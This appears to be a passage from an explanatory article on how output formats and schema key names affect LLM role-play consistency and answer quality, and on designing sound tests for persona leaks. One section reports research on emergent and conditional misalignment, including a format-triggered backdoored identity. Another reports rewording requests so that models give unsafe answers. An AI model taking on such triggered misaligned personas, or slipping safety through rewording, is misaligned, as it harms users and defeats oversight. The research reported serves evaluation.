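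Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested longer writing by giving models 500 writing tasks and asking for the results in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents. A program removed the LaTeX commands before an LLM judge scored the text, so their appearance couldn't affect the score. On a 100-point scale, Qwen3-8B still scored 10.1 points lower than when it wrote freely, and GPT-5-nano scored 4.0 points lower. When the models wrote freely and then converted the text to LaTeX, the gaps shrank to 2.5 and 0.5 points.

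LaTeX is much more elaborate than Marta's two fields, and the judge scored quality rather than character. But separating the steps would be especially easy in Marta's case. The model could write her message as ordinary text, and a few lines of code could put it into the "message" field without a second call to the model. A separate call could then classify her mood from the finished message. The refund agent would receive the same JSON, and the model would never have to write Marta's words as JSON.

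### Field names as instructions

A developer who keeps the JSON request can still rename the fields. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested whether these names, called keys, affect the answers. An enforced schema makes the model write each key just before its value, so a key can influence the value much as an earlier field can.

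Le gave seven open-weight models mathematics problems to answer in a JSON object with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The key for the reasoning field was either the neutral "steps" or the instruction "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | "steps" in prompt and schema | Instruction in enforced key only | Instruction in prompt and key |
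|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06% | 79.38% | 73.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27% | 89.08% | 88.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38% | 69.83% | 76.72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57% | 89.76% | 91.13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40% | 15.39% | 23.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50% | 48.45% | 68.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53% | 76.35% | 82.79% |

Changing only the enforced key raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12. The prompt still showed a schema with the key "steps", so the models read one key and had to write another. Llama-3.2-3B gained 8 points when the two keys matched, which suggests that the mismatch caused the drop. But the opposite mismatch, with the instruction in the prompt and "steps" in the enforced schema, raised its accuracy by 3 points, so mismatches don't always lower accuracy.

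Developers usually show a model the schema they enforce, so the last column is probably their best guide. Six of the seven models improved there. The effects were smaller and mostly uncertain on a harder set of problems. When Le made the models' output more random, the key alone still helped Qwen2.5-7B and hurt Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, but its effect on the DeepSeek model changed from a 6-point gain to a 13-point loss.

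Marta's developer could use the same mechanism by renaming "message" to "in_character_reply". The enforced key would work like a required role field with only one permitted value, without adding a field.

Le didn't test roles, so it is unknown whether a key such as "in_character_reply" would help. The instruction in Le's experiment was to show working, which often helps with mathematics, but "in_character_reply" gives Marta's model no information about how she talks. It might encourage the model to write as an actor playing Marta, with stage directions. A name such as "marta_says_to_shop" identifies the speaker and the listener without mentioning a performance. It makes sense for the developer to use whichever name they choose in the prompt as well.

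### When a format brings out another persona

The clearest evidence that a format can change who a model claims to be comes from models deliberately trained on bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or extreme answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of such answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

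Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether adding harmless training data removes the problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. When they asked it questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", at most about 2% of its answers were misaligned. That rose to 31.2% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. The template it was given included the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", so the reference to coding may have mattered as much as the format.

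Another experiment they describe involved identity directly. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Only the 90 questions asked for the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The trained model normally identified itself as ChatGPT. When researchers asked its name and requested the markers, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

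These results show that a model can learn to connect an identity with an output format, even from a small share of its training data. The models had unusual training, so the results don't show that JSON gives an ordinary model a different identity. But a role that a developer wants to keep could also become tied to a format. If Marta's developer trained a model on her conversations in plain text and then asked it for JSON, the model might play her less consistently. Writing the training conversations in the agent's JSON format would avoid that mismatch.

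## How to test for leaks and what a result can show

A developer has to test a particular agent to learn how a format affects it. Suppose Marta's developer is considering the role field from the echoing experiment. Comparing a plain-text Marta with one that fills in "role" and "message" under an enforced schema would show whether the combined changes help, but not which of them makes the difference.

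### Nine versions of Marta

The developer can separate the causes by running nine versions of Marta with the same model, settings and scenes. The percentages below are invented. Each is the share of runs in which at least one of her messages was out of character.

| | Message only | Weather, then message | Role, then message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | version 1: 20% | version 2: 19% | version 3: 12% |
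| JSON requested | version 4: 18% | version 5: 16% | version 6: 10% |
| JSON enforced | version 7: 17% | version 8: 15% | version 9: 9% |

In the plain-text versions, Marta writes her role or the weather on a first line, which the program deletes before passing the message on. The weather is a placebo of about the same length as the role, since the instructions ask for either "your role in this conversation, in about eight words" or "today's weather, in about eight words".

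| Compare | What the difference measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | asking for JSON | 2 points lower |
| 4 and 7 | enforcing the schema | 1 point lower |
| 7 and 8 | writing something else before the message | 2 points lower |
| 8 and 9 | stating the role instead of the weather | 6 points lower |

Here the full package lowers the rate from 20% to 9%, and stating the role accounts for 6 of those 11 points. In plain text (versions 2 and 3), stating the role lowers the rate by 7 points, so the developer could get most of the benefit without JSON.

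Running all nine versions is worthwhile because effects don't always add up. Le measures this with an interaction term. If $R_{00}$ is the result with neither of two changes, $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$ are the results with one each, and $R_{11}$ is the result with both, then

$$\Delta_{\text{int}} = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}.$$

In Le's mathematics test, putting the instruction only in the enforced key raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and putting it only in the prompt raised it by 2.6. These gains add up to 6.9 points, but putting the instruction in both places lowered accuracy by 2.0, an interaction of −8.9 points. A developer who had tested each change only separately would have combined them and lowered the model's accuracy.

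The comparison of versions 4 and 7 is valid only if both receive the same prompt. Some providers add their own explanation of the format to the prompt when they enforce a schema, so the comparison is most reliable on a model that the developer runs directly.

### Choosing a placebo

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo with simulated traders that answered in a strict JSON schema. Each trader had a mandate, such as preserving capital. Some received a reminder of it at every step, and others received regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same place. The results indicated that the reminder worked through its content rather than its position. That placebo was in the model's input, whereas Marta writes hers, but the comparison works the same way.

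The reminders also helped cautious traders in quiet markets but made aggressive traders behave worse. An average over both would have hidden this, so the developer should test several customers as well as Marta.

Another character's role would make a poor placebo. *PsyAgent* (2026) describes a control prompt that averaged 513.92 tokens, close to the real prompt's 514.27, but took its content from a different personality profile. That content may have contradicted the rest of the prompt, so the control couldn't isolate the effect of removing the right profile. Similarly, if Marta's placebo field contained "hotel receptionist", it might cause the failures that the developer is trying to count. The field's name could cause the same problem, because Le's results show that a name can work as an instruction.

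Some versions of Marta may write longer messages, which gives them more chances to go wrong. If the role field makes her write more, the extra length is part of the field's effect, so the main result should be the difference without adjustment for length. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) also treats length as a step between cause and effect. An adjusted difference can show how much of the effect comes from longer messages.

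### Scenes that can expose a failure

In short tests, the program should replay the same lines from the refund agent to every version of Marta. A live refund agent would answer each version differently, and the conversations would diverge after a few turns.

Each scene needs a twin that differs only in the secret fact, as in Zhang's test of hidden knowledge. For example, if the program sends Marta's model the shop's rules, rule 7B could allow £50 in one scene and £70 in its twin. Each scene also needs a question Marta can answer, such as what she paid. Without one, she could look perfectly discreet just by never saying anything definite.

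Some failures don't show in the conversation. Fraile Navarro's agents, for example, chatted normally while speaking as Claude. After the last scored turn, the program should therefore copy the conversation and ask in the copy who is speaking. Asking earlier could change how Marta behaves in the scored turns.

The test conversations also need to be as long as the ones Marta will have in use. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so a three-turn test would have missed most of it. In Safder and colleagues' simulated market crash, the gap between traders with and without reminders was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first.

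Each question also needs to be tested in more than one wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests. They put each request in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. No form was the most dangerous for every model. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in the original form got an unsafe answer in at least one other form.

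Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so some of the new failures could have been luck. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, at the setting with the least randomness. The wording of the answers often changed, but none of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. So for those two models, the new failures came from the rewording.

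Marta's developer can reword the refund agent's questions in the same way. "When did you buy it?" could become "Do you remember the purchase date?" or "Roughly how long have you had the kettle?" Marta will probably run with more randomness, so her results will vary even when the wording doesn't. If she fails in 5% of runs regardless of wording, five runs will include at least one failure 23% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). A fair test therefore compares five wordings with five repetitions of one wording.

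Someone should also check that the rewordings keep the meaning. Zhou and colleagues' LLM judge rated only 82.4% of the indirect questions as preserving the original intent. In their tests, one form on average exposed about 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and three forms exposed about 85%. These coverage figures may not apply to other sets of forms.

### Scoring every field of every output

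The program should sort the original outputs into schema-valid, invalid, refused, cut off and empty, and keep them all in the total.

*ExtractBench* shows how much a score can depend on whether invalid outputs are counted. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted data from 35 PDF documents into JSON. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of the fields were correct. When the researchers counted the fields of invalid outputs as failures, the figure was 4.6%. They warn that the valid outputs are a biased sample, because models tended to succeed on the easier documents.

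When the researchers repeated the test with the providers' enforced formats, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected one of the schemas. Marta's schema is far simpler, but her developer should still count rejected requests.

Suppose 70 of 100 runs with the requested format produce valid output, and seven of those 70 contain an out-of-character message. Dropping the other 30 runs gives a rate of 10%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on what those 30 contain. An invalid output can't contain a leak as defined here, but it can still be out of character, for example by saying "I'm an AI" in plain text, so someone has to read the invalid outputs too.

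For valid outputs, the developer should score each field separately, and score the message on voice, identity, interests and knowledge. A single total can hide a change in the kind of failure. In Fraile Navarro's sessions without a continuous role description, five of ten agents replied with only the code word after one heartbeat, and none did after 15. The agents disowned Paul about as often after 15 heartbeats as after one, but more of them did so in words.

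Fields that may be empty need one more distinction. *ExtractBench* separates a value that is present, an explicit null, and a field that is missing altogether. Applied to Marta's "purchase_date" field, this gives six outcomes:

| Output | Her prompt gives a date | Her prompt gives no date |
|---|---|---|
| A date | correct if it matches | invented |
| Null | wrongly declined | correct |
| Field missing | omitted | broke the schema, but invented nothing |

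Counting null and missing together would give a model credit for declining when it had merely left the field out.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose version 9 stays in character in all of its first 20 runs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%.$$

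Fraile Navarro's 20 clean sessions with a continuous role description are convincing when compared with the many failures without one. On their own, they are still consistent with a failure rate as high as one in every seven or eight sessions, the one-sided 95% upper bound.

Showing with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, because $0.99^{298}$ is just above 0.05 and $0.99^{299}$ is just below it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same number for tests of harmful output. When every run is clean, the upper bound on the leak rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. A plan that allows one leak needs 473 runs to support the same claim.

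An agent that rarely fails on any single turn can still fail in many conversations. If Marta has a 1% chance of failing on each turn and the turns are independent, she fails at least once in 39.5% of 50-turn conversations ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). To keep that figure below 5%, her failure rate per turn must be no more than about 0.1%, and showing this takes roughly 2,900 turns without a failure.

Turns in the same conversation usually aren't independent, though, because a message that breaks character stays in the history and may make another more likely. Treating each conversation as a single test avoids this problem. If 59 conversations of 50 turns each contain no failures, the developer can conclude that fewer than 5% of such conversations contain one. That comes to 2,950 turns, so the safer method requires hardly any more testing.

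Kaur gives a formula for how much repeated measurements lose when they resemble each other. If each group has $m$ measurements with a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ measurements carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 turns from 30 conversations are worth about 158. The developer should therefore always state the unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

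Comparing two versions takes more runs than putting a limit on one version's leak rate. The usual formula gives about 460 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 9%. Using the same scenes for both versions reduces this somewhat. Kaur's figure for a fall from 1% to 0.5% is 4,670 per version. A developer who can't run nine versions at that scale could keep versions 1, 7, 8 and 9, which still separate the role statement from the rest.

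These numbers hold only if the test catches every failure. The developer can check this with a positive control, which is an agent known to fail, such as one whose system prompt tells her to quote rule 7B. If the test catches only half of such failures, 299 apparently clean runs show a failure rate below 2%, not 1%. The controls should include subtle failures too, or the test will seem to catch more than it does.

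### Correcting the judge

A program can check whether Marta quoted the wrong figure, but checking voice and interests takes a reader. For thousands of messages, that reader is usually an LLM judge. Shekkizhar and colleagues had four models judge the same sample of conversations for echoing.

| Judge | Conversations flagged | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the study's main judge | 28.0% | – |
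| GPT-120B | 38.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 40.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2% | 79.6% |

The choice of judge changed the rate by up to 18 points, more than the role field's likely effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o disagreed on 20.4% of the conversations, and their totals differed by 18.2 points. This means that about 19.3% of the conversations must have been flagged only by GPT-4.1 and about 1.1% only by GPT-4o. Apparently, the two judges agreed on the clear cases, but GPT-4.1 flagged more of the borderline ones.

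Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that GPT-4o was the strictest about what counts as echoing, so their rates may be too low. Their own comparison with human reviewers doesn't support this. They say that people reviewed 150 conversations, but the published percentages for each domain fit 30 conversations, or 90 in all:

| | Reviewers found echoing | Reviewers found none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flagged echoing | 39 | 6 |
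| GPT-4o flagged nothing | 2 | 43 |

GPT-4o flagged 45 of these conversations and the reviewers found echoing in 41, so the judge slightly overcounted.

What does this imply for the 9% that GPT-4o flagged with the role field? The answer depends on which of the judge's error rates stays the same. Suppose that its flags are as reliable as in the validation sample. Then 39 of every 45 flagged conversations contain echoing, as do 2 of every 45 unflagged ones, and the true rate is about 12%:

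$$0.09 \times \frac{39}{45} + 0.91 \times \frac{2}{45} \approx 0.118.$$

This assumption is doubtful because, as echoing becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags.

The alternative is to assume that the judge keeps the same sensitivity $q_1$, the share of real echoes it flags, and the same specificity $q_0$, the share of clean conversations it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction based on these. If the judge flags a share $\hat{p}$, the estimated true rate is

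$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The validation sample can't supply $q_1$ and $q_0$ directly, because the researchers chose flagged conversations for half of it. Without adjustment, it would give a specificity of 43/49, or 88%. That implies false alarms in 12% of clean conversations, more than the 9% of all conversations that the judge flagged, so the formula would return a negative rate.

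Reweighting fixes this. In the comparison of judges, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations, so the flagged row of the table gets a weight of 0.28 and the unflagged row 0.72:

| Share of all conversations | Echoing | No echoing |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.28 × 39/45 = 0.243 | 0.28 × 6/45 = 0.037 |
| Not flagged | 0.72 × 2/45 = 0.032 | 0.72 × 43/45 = 0.688 |

Sensitivity is then 0.243 / 0.275, or 88.4%, and specificity is 0.688 / 0.725, or 94.9%. With these values, a flagged rate of 9% corresponds to a true rate of about 5%:

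$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{0.09 + 0.949 - 1}{0.949 + 0.884 - 1} \approx 0.046.$$

The second estimate seems more plausible, but it assumes that 28% was the typical share of conversations flagged without the schema. It also depends heavily on the number of false alarms. The reviewers found six. If they had found three, the estimate would be about 7%, and if they had found nine, it would be about 2%.

It also assumes that the judge does equally well with and without the role field, although echoes that survive the role field could be subtler and harder to spot. If the judge's accuracy differs, the corrected result can be wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and applied one model's judge corrections to both. The corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence, because the judge graded one model's answers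 much more accurately than the other's.

Marta can avoid these assumptions by using human review within each version. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 1,000 conversations in version 9. The developer reads all 90, along with a random 100 of the other 910. If 60 of the flagged conversations and one of the unflagged 100 are real failures, the unflagged 910 contain an estimated 9 failures. That makes about 69 failures in 1,000 conversations, or 6.9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, so extra time is best spent reading more unflagged conversations. Whoever reads the conversations shouldn't know which version they came from.

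### What follows from a leak

One confirmed leak disproves the claim that the schema prevents leaks. It doesn't show that leaks are common, and a single failure can even be evidence of a lower failure rate. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, 1% and 0.5%, in a test with 520 prompts. Exactly one harmful answer is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

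To find out why Marta says she is Claude, the developer has to restore or change one thing at a time. She might have said the same thing in plain text, so the developer has to compare versions with and without the format before attributing the leak to it.

If no leak appears, the developer can put an upper limit on the leak rate for that model, prompt and mix of scenes. The limit doesn't apply to customers who differ from those in the test, or to a later version of the model. If Marta fails only in a situation that is rare in the test but common in use, a clean result is almost no evidence of how she will do.

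A leak in only one field can help to locate the problem:

| What leaked | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The message is wrong and the stated role is right | Checking the role field would miss this failure |
| The stated role is wrong and the message is right | Rejecting outputs for a wrong role would discard good messages |
| Both are wrong in the same way | The agent may have changed roles before it began to write |
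| Only the purchase date is wrong | The field may need an escape value, and Marta's role may be fine |

By counting these patterns, the developer can estimate how well a filter would work. If the role field is also wrong in eight of ten out-of-character messages, a filter on that field would catch eight and miss two. The developer also needs to know how often the filter would reject good messages.

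### When agents stand in for people

Researchers also use agents like Marta to simulate groups of people, and an agent that responds to irrelevant details can then produce a false finding about society. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The agents in the study played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers described every agent as a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, and varied only whether that description was laid out as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

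GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. Changing how the program presented the game's history had little effect on GPT-5.2.

A leak could distort a simulation in the same way, although Ye and colleagues didn't look for leaks. Suppose a researcher uses a thousand simulated customers to test whether an apology makes people accept a smaller refund. If the default assistant's agreeableness affects all of them equally, the simulation will overstate how many people accept, but its estimate of the apology's effect might still be about right. If the apology itself prompts the agents to behave like polite assistants, the measured effect could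 come entirely from the model.

The researcher can check by scoring the customers' interests separately with and without the apology, then repeating the study with reworded descriptions and other models. Ye and colleagues suggest labelling a finding "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on choices unrelated to the claim, such as layout. They distinguish this from a finding that holds only under certain social conditions, such as when the customer is poor, which may be a real limit on the claim.

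They also ask for stronger checks for more ambitious claims. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, mainly to rule out a quirk of one prompt or model. If the shop plans to change its refund policy because of the result, the checks should cover the customers' descriptions, their memory and the rules of the conversation. Even then, a stable result shows only that the simulated customers behave consistently, so the shop would still need to try the apology on real customers.
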